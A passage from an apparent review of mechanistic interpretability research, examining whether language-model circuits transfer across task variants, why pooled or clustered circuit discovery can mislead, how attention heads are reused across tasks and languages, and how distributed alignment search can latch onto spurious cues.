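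The median floor was 5.6 points and the largest was 21.9. Rai and colleagues excluded a 137th pair, with coloured boxes in Qwen, because its floor was about 122 points. The intact and fully ablated models scored almost the same on those prompts, which makes faithfulness unstable.

The floor accounts for chance in the test prompts but not in the discovery prompts. Another set of 600 prompts from the same variant would give a somewhat different circuit and a somewhat different score, so a score just below the floor is weaker evidence of failure than it appears.

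| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If we count each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Many of these pairs also share circuits. In each of two models, eight circuits, one for each position in the list, form 28 pairs, so one unusual circuit can affect seven results.

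### What one-way transfer can mean

The most striking example comes from the position variants of entity binding, where each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one of them. In Qwen, the circuits for the first and last positions score as follows.

| Circuit found on | Tested on first position | Tested on eighth position |
|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Eighth position | 1.22 | 0.93 |

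The first-position circuit has a shortfall of 0.66 on the eighth position, while the eighth-position circuit has none on the first. (Rai and colleagues' main text describes the first-position circuit as falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but their full results give it 0.80 on its own prompts. The 0.93 belongs to the eighth-position circuit.)

In the full results, the first-position circuit scores 0.80, 0.89, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.68 on the first seven positions, then 0.27 on the eighth and last. Most of the drop comes at the end of the list, which suggests that Qwen processes the last item differently, rather than that the circuit becomes steadily less effective with distance. Circuits for the second to sixth positions also score much lower on the eighth position than on their own.

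Rai and colleagues give two possible explanations for one-way transfer: one mechanism may contain the other, or two distinct mechanisms may share some parts. Llama's handling of indirect objects seems to fit the first. Its circuit for three people, two of whom give something to the third, scores 0.98 both on its own prompts and on those with two people. The circuit for two people scores 0.90 on its own prompts but only 0.57 on those with three. Tracking three names may require everything used to track two, plus something more. The study of agreement described earlier found a similar asymmetry: activations from longer templates worked in the simplest one, but not the reverse. If this pattern is common, researchers who want a circuit that transfers should look for it on the harder version of the task.

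A one-way result can also come from a poor circuit. Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. It does poorly on every other list length, while all six other circuits beat it on three-item lists. The six resulting one-way pairs are not good evidence about how Qwen processes lists.

The two name orders in GPT-2 are a more complicated case. The circuit for prompts that mention the recipient first scores 0.59 on its own prompts and 0.52 on the other order. This drop is small, but the transfer counts as a failure because the other order's own circuit scores 0.85. Rai and colleagues also built circuits for GPT-2 by patching each connection separately, without gradients. The recipient-first circuit then scored 0.87 on its own prompts and 0.54 on the other order, while the recipient-second circuit scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on the other order. The asymmetry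 remains even though both circuits score well on their own prompts, so weak attribution scores cannot fully explain it. Activation patching itself can therefore produce a circuit that doesn't carry over to another version of the task.

Some of the successes are doubtful too, because only scores that are too low count as failures. Qwen's circuit for eight-item lists scores 1.98 on two-item lists, which counts as a successful transfer. So would the ratio of 2.59 that Nainani and colleagues traced to a side effect of ablation. Counting scores that are too high as failures would remove some of the successes, and requiring every circuit to work well on the version it was found on would remove some of the failures, so the split of 43, 86 and 7 is best treated as a rough guide.

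### The pairs that failed in both directions

Rai and colleagues take failure in both directions as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of the seven pairs are between names and letters, one in each model. A fourth, in Llama, is between prompts with three people and prompts with an extra sentence about the recipient. The last three pair the eighth position in entity binding with the first in Llama and with the third and fourth in Qwen.

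The failures differ in size. Qwen's circuit for the third position falls 53.8 points short when tested on the eighth. Its circuit for the eighth falls 5.9 points short when tested on the fourth, just above the floor of 5.3, and still scores 0.92 there. This second shortfall is a technical failure at most, and a new sample of discovery prompts might well reverse it.

The difference between names and letters is more convincing. It appears in all three models, and in GPT-2 the circuits from direct patching also fall short, by 28 points in one direction and 29 in the other. But the letter prompts change more than the names. They end in "gave a drink to Person", so the model can locate letters that followed "Person" earlier in the sentence, a cue that ordinary names don't provide. The two variants may use different mechanisms because of this extra cue.

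The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two random sets of connections of the same size overlapped by 0.026. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by only 0.58, so an overlap of 0.55 is close to what one would see without changing the variant.

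### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues show why it can be misleading to pool variants of a task before looking for a circuit, even when the aim is to include connections that a circuit found on one variant would miss. They use pairs of tasks that clearly need different circuits.

In Llama, the circuit for addition scores 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scores 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit of the usual size, extracted from a discovery set of 600 prompts, half from each task, scores 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Someone who saw only these last two scores could easily conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both tasks.

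However, pooling seems to have mostly combined two separate sets of connections. Of the pooled circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

This happens because circuit discovery averages each connection's score over all the prompts. Suppose one connection scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.1 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so the specialised connection is added to the circuit first. The circuit also has plenty of room for specialised connections. The pooled circuit contains only 43% of the connections in the addition circuit yet does equally well on addition, so many of the others were not needed.

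The effect also appears with an uneven mixture. In GPT-2, a circuit found on sequence completion alone scores −0.47 on indirect objects. When 30% of the discovery set is indirect-object prompts, the circuit reaches 88% of the faithfulness of one found on indirect objects alone.

With EAP-IG, all ten combinations of model and task pair showed the pattern, and no pooled circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. Direct patching gave the same pattern on the only pair Rai and colleagues could feasibly test, indirect objects and sequence completion in GPT-2. Attribution patching, a simpler method that doesn't average gradients, showed it in seven of nine cases. In one of the exceptions, Llama's pooled circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured addition. Pooling can therefore hide separate mechanisms, but it doesn't always.

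The same thing can happen within a single task. A researcher who pools many templates will often get a circuit that is faithful to all of them. This circuit helps predict which parts of the model matter on those templates. But it does not show that the model processes them in the same way, and it gives little reason to expect the circuit to work on a template outside the pool.

### Sorting the prompts first

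Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. For each prompt, their method scores every connection and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. It then compresses each set to 20 numbers and groups similar prompts using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Finally, it runs ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

The method groups prompts without labels for task or variant. When Rai and colleagues mixed several tasks, every group in all three models still contained prompts from only one task. The resulting circuits tended to work on their own task and fail on the others. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked moderately well on all the tasks.

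Variants of a single task are harder to separate. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 87% to 100% of prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant. Four of the seven then gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed this pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

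Rai and colleagues also had to specify how many groups the method should make. When the method determined the number automatically, it typically split two or three variants into about ten groups. A researcher with a new dataset would not know the right number, so the within-task results show what the method can recover when that number is supplied.

A clean group may still share its mechanism with other groups. In GPT-2, the method formed a group of 196 prompts, 189 of which were for the simplest kind of sequence completion. Yet the circuit for each of the three kinds transferred to the other two. The groups are useful hypotheses, but researchers still have to test them by running each circuit on the other groups' prompts.

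### Do different templates use different circuits?

The original work on indirect objects pooled prompts that mentioned the recipient first with prompts that mentioned it second. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used features from sparse autoencoders to compare one prompt of each kind in GPT-2 Small, and found subtle differences between the two circuits. Nainani and colleagues noticed that the model did better on their confusing prompts when the recipient came first.

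*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, identifying which earlier outputs caused each attention head to attend to particular tokens. The researchers applied it to prompts with both name orders and 15 different wordings, then clustered the circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia 160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording.

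The GPT-2 result helps reconcile the earlier findings. Head 9.9, which copies the answer to the output, appears in both groups of circuits but receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, this cue would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general signs of sentence structure. A study will therefore find reuse if it compares heads, but a difference if it compares the information passing between them. The labels are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that passed a statistical test.

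Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, make the stronger claim that different templates activate distinct circuits. They searched for a circuit separately on each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, identifying indirect objects and comparing numbers. The circuits varied with the template in every case. For agreement in GPT-2, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

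Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there is no limit to the number of templates. When they took a circuit that was supposed to encourage plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, the model favoured singular verbs. Training models with very few nonzero weights, which makes circuits smaller, did not clearly help. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

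Their evidence does not establish the general conclusion, however. All the agreement templates fell into two groups, so the number of circuits may grow far more slowly than the number of templates. If a task has a few mechanisms that each cover many templates, researchers might still be able to find them all.

Low overlap is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, as the word-frequency experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed. The study checked that its tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and another meant it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

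These findings are compatible, since one study changed words within a template and the others changed the template. But Franco et al. and Wu et al. mostly compare what the circuits contain, so the transfer tests by Rai et al. are better evidence that some changes of template or content make a functional difference. Those tests also show that many such changes don't.

### Does a change of circuit affect the model's accuracy?

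A model might use several circuits for one task and still do all of it well. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks whether accuracy tends to be lower when the circuit changes from one type of problem to another. He scores the importance of every connection for each type, ranks the connections, and calculates the correlation between the rankings for two types. A high correlation means that the same connections matter most for both. Because the scores are measured separately for each type, the method does not test whether a circuit found on one type explains the model's behaviour on another.

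Sun applied the measure to addition in Gemma 2 2B, which has more than 79,000 connections. Each number had between one and eight digits, giving 64 types of problem. When he linked types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families:

- numbers of equal length
- numbers whose lengths differ by one digit
- a longer first number
- a longer second number
- a second number with a single digit

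A model that had fully learned addition would treat 12345678 + 12 and 12 + 12345678 alike. Gemma's importance profiles differed between the two orders. Its accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, and was generally higher when the longer number came first. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer.

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one family, and 80% of the possible families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. The rank correlation also gives equal weight to every connection, including the many thousands that probably have almost no effect. The differences in accuracy line up with the families, but Sun did not intervene on the circuits to test whether making them more alike would improve accuracy. The 
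families and the accuracy differences could both reflect something else about the problems, such as which formats were common in the training data.

Sun's second experiment used logical expressions and the model phi-1.5. When the only operator is "not", adding brackets never changes the answer, yet the model's importance profile changed and its accuracy fell by 40%. When expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, and here the profile changed but accuracy stayed stable. Sun considers this change desirable because the model has to take the brackets into account. Researchers can therefore use a change in the profile to predict a drop in accuracy only if they already know that the two kinds of input call for the same procedure.

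## Do the same attention heads matter across tasks and languages?

Studies that compare different tasks and languages report a good deal of reuse of components, even though circuits often failed when Rai and colleagues moved them between versions of one task. Some of this reuse probably reflects a shared operation, and some arises because a model needs certain parts for almost anything it does.

### Heads that make a model repeat the wrong answer

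Language models tend to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when those words don't answer the question. This is called contextual entrainment. For example, given "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model is more likely to continue with "Tokyo" because of the first sentence. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, asked whether the same attention heads cause this error across different relations, such as the capitals of countries and the colours of objects. They tested 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, grouped into four families: associations, attributes, parts and wholes, and categories.

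The researchers chose the heads by training an on-off switch for each of the model's 1,024 heads, rather than by patching. They rewarded combinations that moved the model back towards the correct answer when switched off, and kept the 80 heads with the highest scores. This method is supervised, although it fits only one number per head.

Let M be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the distractor ("Tokyo"). The recovery score for a set of heads is the fraction of the drop in M caused by the distractor sentence that switching off the heads reverses. If the sentence lowers M from 5 to 2, and switching off the heads raises it to 4.4, the score is (4.4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.8. A score above 1 means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly than it did without the distractor sentence.

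| Heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on the same relation | 1.40 |
| Found on another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
| Found on a relation in another family | 0.84 |
| Random | −0.09 |
| Random, from the same layers | −0.32 |

Heads found on one relation therefore cancel most of the distractor's effect on unrelated relations, though 40% less of it than on the relation where they were found. The random sets are a good control because general damage to the model would not restore the right answer. The ordering was the same in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

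The searches also often selected the same heads. Zheng and Shi's search on a mixture of all the relations selected 80 heads. On average, 33 of these were also in any given single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. They also point out that 75 of the 80 appear in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets, though 19 random sets of the same size would cover about 63.

The mixed set had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than each relation's own heads. Its training data included the relations on which it was tested, so this does not show transfer to a new relation. Part of the score also comes from switching heads off by setting their output to zero. In a gentler test on 100 prompts, Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same question without the distractor. The mixed set then recovered 60% of the loss, compared with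 6.5% for heads that the searches rarely selected.

### Agreement in 29 languages

Moving to another language changes nearly every token in the prompt. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", translated into each language. They patched one head at a time between prompts with different pronouns and scored each head by how far the patch restored the right verb ending. Within each model, they then calculated the correlation between the head scores for pairs of languages.

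Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 for one of the patches between "we" and "they" to 0.69 for one between "I" and "you". It varied much more across pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

This is evidence that a patching profile recurs across languages, but not that a fixed set of heads transfers between them. Gidi and colleagues patched each language separately and did not test transfer directly, for example by switching off the heads found in Spanish and measuring agreement in Finnish. They also correlated absolute values, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match.

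Their main control is a comparison with Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't change in the tested contrasts. The maps for these four languages were much less similar to the others. English verbs change only in the third person singular, and in all six models the English map was closer to the maps for the conjugating languages when the contrast involved that form. This fits the idea that the heads specifically handle agreement. However, if the same verb form is correct after both pronouns, patching has little to restore, and a map of small, noisy effects will correlate poorly with any other map. The control would be stronger if patching in these four languages had produced equally large effects in different heads.

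Gidi and colleagues also compared what the shared heads attend to. They divided each head's attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and found an average similarity of 0.93 between languages. This figure is high partly because "everything else" receives most of the attention in every group. Even the average profiles for conjugating and non-conjugating languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.98. The study does not compare the shared heads with random heads, which would show how much similarity to expect anyway.

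### Recognising a task from examples

A model can often learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". This in-context learning requires the model to recognise which labels are possible and to choose the right one for a new review. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) looked for attention heads that do each of these, mainly in Llama 3 8B.

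They selected heads by measuring their outputs, without any intervention. A head's task-recognition score is the length of Pa, where a is the head's output at the last token and P projects onto the subspace spanned by the output vectors of the label words. A high score means the head writes strongly in directions that affect the labels' probabilities. A second score picks out task-learning heads, which favour the correct label over the wrong ones. For each dataset, they put the top 3% of heads on each score, about 30 heads, into the corresponding set.

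Ablation supports the view that task-recognition and task-learning heads do different jobs. Averaged over seven classification datasets, removing the task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels of any kind from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the task-learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. The heads were selected separately for each dataset, so these averages don't show whether heads selected on one dataset do the same job on another.

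Across the 21 pairs of datasets, the sets of task-recognition heads overlapped more than the sets of task-learning heads did. Yang and colleagues conclude that task recognition uses the same heads whatever the task, while the heads used for task learning vary with the dataset. Many of the task-recognition heads are also induction heads, which attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copy it. Induction heads would be useful for every prompt in the study, since each one lists texts followed by labels.

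However, when they replaced the labels in the examples with arbitrary symbols such as "0" and "1", removing the task-recognition heads had little effect. Heads that recognised any set of labels should have mattered there too. After a milder change, from "positive" and "negative" to "favourable" and "unfavourable", heads selected with the original labels still affected performance, and in five of six models they did so more than heads selected by a simpler method. The heads may therefore depend on what the labels mean, which would make them less general than the overlap between datasets suggests.

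### Following different instructions

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found less reuse of individual components. They compared base Llama models with versions trained to follow instructions, on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks include writing without commas, adding a title and answering entirely in capital letters.

For each task, they first found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it. They then copied the weights of one head or neuron from the instruction-tuned model into the base model and measured how much of the difference between the models along that direction this removed. They also ran a form of activation patching that takes the activation from the tuned model's run on the same prompt.

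The highest-scoring heads and neurons overlapped little between tasks. A direct test of transfer restored the top 2,000 neurons for one task from the earlier part of the network, under 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, and measured performance on all six tasks. Recovery was usually strongest on the task used to find the neurons, especially when they were found by weight patching. The other tasks showed some recovery, so the neuron sets were not completely separate.

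The arrangement of components did recur. On each task, neurons in early layers seemed to introduce the instruction, heads in middle layers gathered and routed it, and neurons in later layers turned it into output. This pattern could help a researcher decide where to look on a seventh task, but not predict which neurons would matter there.

Some of the low overlap may be noise in the ranking. Sun and colleagues screened neurons with a gradient estimate, much as attribution patching does for activations. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 80% of the top 1,000 neurons by this estimate were also in the top 1,000 by exact calculation, but in the 8- and 13-billion-parameter models only about half were. They also used only the six tasks with the clearest directions, because the directions for the rest of IFEval were too weak to use.

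### Components that matter for every task

A component can transfer perfectly across tasks without explaining how the model performs any of them. Some attention heads act as attention sinks, directing most of their attention to the first token whatever the prompt contains. If removing such a head disrupts the model in general, the head will look important for addition, agreement and every other task a researcher tries.

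Li and Subramani tested for this problem by asking whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. They selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, then built the task's circuit from the components selected in at least half of the examples. They removed each circuit in turn and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy lost on it when the other tasks' circuits are removed.

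They did this with circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They scored components with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient differently.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
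| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When circuits are found with EAP-IG, removing the one for science questions hurts performance on addition about as much as removing the one for addition. Neuron circuits are far more specific but much less consistent. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so using finer units did not make circuits both specific and consistent.

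The overlap between circuits follows the same pattern. By Rai and colleagues' measure, EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions. The scoring method mattered more than the task, since EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

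These results are better evidence about MLP blocks than about attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical example's circuit contained between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing that many would disrupt almost any calculation, so removing a task's own circuit could do little more damage than removing another task's. The small difference in damage is a good reason to distrust circuits of this kind, but it does not show that attention heads have no specific roles.

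The three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B attend to different things. One is an attention sink, which gives 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Another gives 74% to the body of the prompt, attending strongly to the digits in addition, the names in indirect-object sentences, and "true" and "false" in Boolean logic. The third divides its attention between the opening token and the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. Simply counting all three as shared components would give them equal weight as evidence of reuse, despite these differences.

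### Is reuse how models generalise?

Li and Subramani consider a more positive reading, that training may lead models to develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt or binding a name to a role, and to apply them to many tasks. On this view, a circuit that works for several tasks may be the reason the model can handle an unfamiliar prompt at all, rather than a failed attempt to find a task-specific circuit. We should then expect the heads that carry out these operations to transfer.

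Two tasks' circuits may share attention heads because the tasks use the same algorithm, or because the model needs those heads for every task. Overlap alone can't show which explanation is right. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect objects also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects, and concluded that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that this comparison doesn't rule out the second explanation.

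A more informative experiment would include a task that is equally difficult but does not require the proposed operation. If a set of heads retrieves items from the prompt, removing it should worsen performance on retrieval tasks and have little effect on the other task. If the model depends on the heads for everything, performance should fall on both. The errors should also differ. A model that has lost only retrieval should still give an answer of the right type, such as the wrong name from the prompt, whereas a model with general damage should give answers that don't fit the question.

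Researchers could also patch the shared heads' activations from one task into another. Suppose a head's activation encodes "the second item" in both a list of boxes and a sentence about two people. Patching it from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer with the second person named. An attention sink carries no information about which item to choose, so patching it should not cause this change, even if removing it badly hurts performance.

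The entrainment study comes closest to the first of these tests. Zheng and Shi switched off the mixed set of 80 heads and gave the model ordinary factual questions with no distractor. The correct answer was among the model's top three predictions 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the intact model, so the model does not need these heads for everything. Switching them off did reduce performance on a set of harder tasks that required the model to learn from its prompt, where the share of correct answers in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

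Switching off heads found on a single relation did more harm. Without the set for capital cities, the top-three score on ordinary questions dropped to 72.2%, and the score on questions about which constellation a star belongs to fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. The search on one relation apparently picked up heads that the model uses to recall facts, as well as heads that make it copy the distractor. In this case, the heads chosen on the wider range of data were more specific to copying.

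## Why can a learned direction fit the training data and miss the mechanism?

A search on narrow data can select the wrong parts of a model, as Zheng and Shi's single-relation searches apparently did. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can likewise select the wrong direction within a single activation. It trains a direction to have a large effect on the training sentences, but the direction with the largest effect there may not be the one the model uses.

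### A wrong direction with a better score

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 0 when the subject of the sentence is singular and 1 when it is plural. The second is 1 when the subject ends in the letter "s" and 0 otherwise. Later layers use only the first coordinate to choose between "is" and "are", so the coordinates' weights in the output are r = (1, 0).

The training sentences use nouns such as "author" and "authors" or "pilot" and "pilots". The spelling changes whenever the number does, so the source activation minus the base activation is d = (1, 1). Swapping along a direction a of length one changes the output by

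(d·a)(a·r).

The first factor is the distance between the two activations along a, and the second is how strongly the output responds to movement along a.

The true direction, a = (1, 0), gives 1 × 1 = 1.00. A direction tilted 22.5 degrees towards the spelling coordinate, a = (0.92, 0.38), gives 1.31 × 0.92 = 1.21. The tilt reduces the output's response from 1 to 0.92 but increases the distance between the activations from 1 to 1.31. The score peaks at this angle, so a method that maximises the effect will select the tilted direction over the true one.

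If the base input is "The boss near the senators" and the source is "The children near the senators", the subject again goes from singular to plural, but the final "s" disappears, so d = (1, −1). The tilted direction scores only 0.50. It scores 0.85 with "child" and "children", neither of which ends in "s".

| What the swap replaces | Cue as in training | No cue | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
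| True direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direction tilted 22.5 degrees | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Direction tilted 45 degrees | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Whole activation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Patching the whole activation scores 1.00 throughout, because it copies both coordinates and the output doesn't depend on the second. The example therefore reproduces Kumon and Yanaka's pattern. It also shows how a learned direction can have a larger effect than the full activation, as Arora and colleagues found in Pythia 31M.

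A test on new nouns might not reveal the problem. "Doctor" and "doctors" follow the same spelling rule as the training nouns, so the tilted direction scores 1.21 on them too. Geiger and colleagues tracked accuracy on both training and unseen test examples in their 2023 paper on DAS. That check can reveal that a direction has memorised its training pairs, but not that it depends on a cue present in both sets.

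### What the example assumes

The example scores a direction by the size of its effect, with no upper limit. DAS minimises a cross-entropy loss, which reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer a probability of 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the whole activation leaves this probability below 1, so a learned swap can lower the loss further by having a larger effect than the full patch.

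Suppose the intact model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 after the source sentence and 0.1 after the base sentence, and "is" has the remaining probability in each case. A score of 1.00 then means that the swap raises the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. With the tilted direction, the swap raises it to 0.957, which reduces the loss to 0.044. When the cue reverses, the tilted direction raises the probability only to 0.5, so the two verbs are equally likely.

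Changing the loss does not necessarily solve this. A variant called CDAS trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all next tokens, so an effect that is too large counts as an error. In the example, two directions reproduce these probabilities exactly. One is the true direction. The other is tilted 45 degrees from it and copies the entire difference between the training activations, but has no effect once the cue reverses. More varied training pairs would distinguish the two.

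The example also assumes that the model ignores spelling. If the model did use spelling, for instance with r = (1, 0.5), a tilted direction would partly describe a real shortcut in the model. Patching the whole activation would then score 1.5 on the training sentences and 0.5 with the cue reversed. So if DAS gets worse while activation patching scores stay steady, that is evidence that the problem lies in the learned direction.

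The cue in the example is perfectly reliable, but a few exceptions would not help much. If the cue reversed in 10% of the training pairs, the direction with the largest average effect would still tilt by 19 degrees. The tilt would disappear only if the cue reversed in half of them. Training with cross-entropy instead would probably give the exceptions more weight, because the swap does worst on them.

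### Many dimensions and few examples

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and any of them may happen to move with the concept. If k irrelevant coordinates each move by 1 along with the true one, the best direction scores

(1 + √(1 + k)) / 2.

One such coordinate gives a score of 1.21, as before, and eight give 2.00. If all eight reverse on new data, the direction's score falls to −0.67, so the swap pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

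With few examples, cues can also arise by chance. Suppose an activation has 2,048 coordinates, and on every training pair each of the 2,047 irrelevant ones moves by 1, up or down at random. Over 400 independent pairs, these movements average out to about 0.05 per coordinate. Across so many coordinates the remainders add up, and the best direction for those pairs tilts 33 degrees away from the relevant coordinate. It scores 1.74 on those pairs and 0.70 on new ones. With 40,000 training pairs, the scores would be 1.01 and 0.99.

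This calculation overstates the risk, because the irrelevant coordinates of a real activation rarely all vary as much as the one that carries the concept. A chance cue, unlike the spelling cue, disappears on new sentences from the same template, so an ordinary held-out test can detect it.

Training a subspace involves many more parameters than training a single direction. In a 4,096-dimensional activation, a direction takes about 4,000 numbers to specify, while a subspace with half of those dimensions takes about 4.2 million. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap, to look for the carried digit in four-digit addition. The paper used 1,024 pairs of problems to train a subspace in each of two versions of a model, and both subspaces took up about half of the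 activation's dimensions.

Neither subspace worked well on new problems. The swap produced the exact answer that a changed carry should give on one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) in one version of the model and on eight of 64 (12.5%) in the other. Accuracy was also low on the 256 pairs used to choose between training runs, at 3.1% and 9.4%. Either overfitting or a search that never found the carry could explain these figures. They show that a method can swap half of an activation and still fail to control the variable it was trained to find.

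### Narrow templates and repeated answers

Adding more sentences from the same template reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove a cue that the template itself produces. In the spelling example, a million regular nouns would produce the same 22.5-degree tilt as a hundred. Kumon and Yanaka therefore caution that DAS may not identify the most relevant mechanism when its dataset lacks diversity.

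A direction can also fit the training data by exploiting the answers. If every source sentence calls for "are", a direction that promotes the word "are" will lower the loss whether or not it represents plural subjects. Kumon and Yanaka used several output words to make this harder. For negative polarity they were limited to "any" and "ever", the only two words that all eight of their contexts allow.

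### Flexible maps can match any algorithm

DAS ordinarily rotates the activation before swapping coordinates, and a rotation can only pick out straight directions and flat subspaces. Some concepts may not have such a simple form, which is a good reason to try more flexible alignment maps. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on flexibility, some map will align any algorithm with any network, given five assumptions:

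1. The possible inputs are countable, as all strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, provided that the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail if a language model's final layer is unable to make some tokens the top prediction, but this seems to be rare.

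The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. In the addition example from *MIB*, the base is 17 + 25, the source is 30 + 47, and the proposed variable is the carried 1. Because every input has its own activation, the map can rewrite the activation so that each new coordinate identifies the entire input. After the swap, one coordinate identifies 30 + 47 and the others still identify 17 + 25. Together they determine the algorithm's answer, 32, so the map can convert them back into an activation that makes the network output 32. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

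This map has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, although the network may never calculate a carry. The map itself identifies both inputs and supplies the answer, and the later layers only turn the chosen activation into a token. The same construction would work for a different algorithm that solves the task, so we could not use perfect accuracy to determine which algorithm the network implements.

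Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a successful alignment is no evidence about the model's mechanism.

### Experiments with flexible maps

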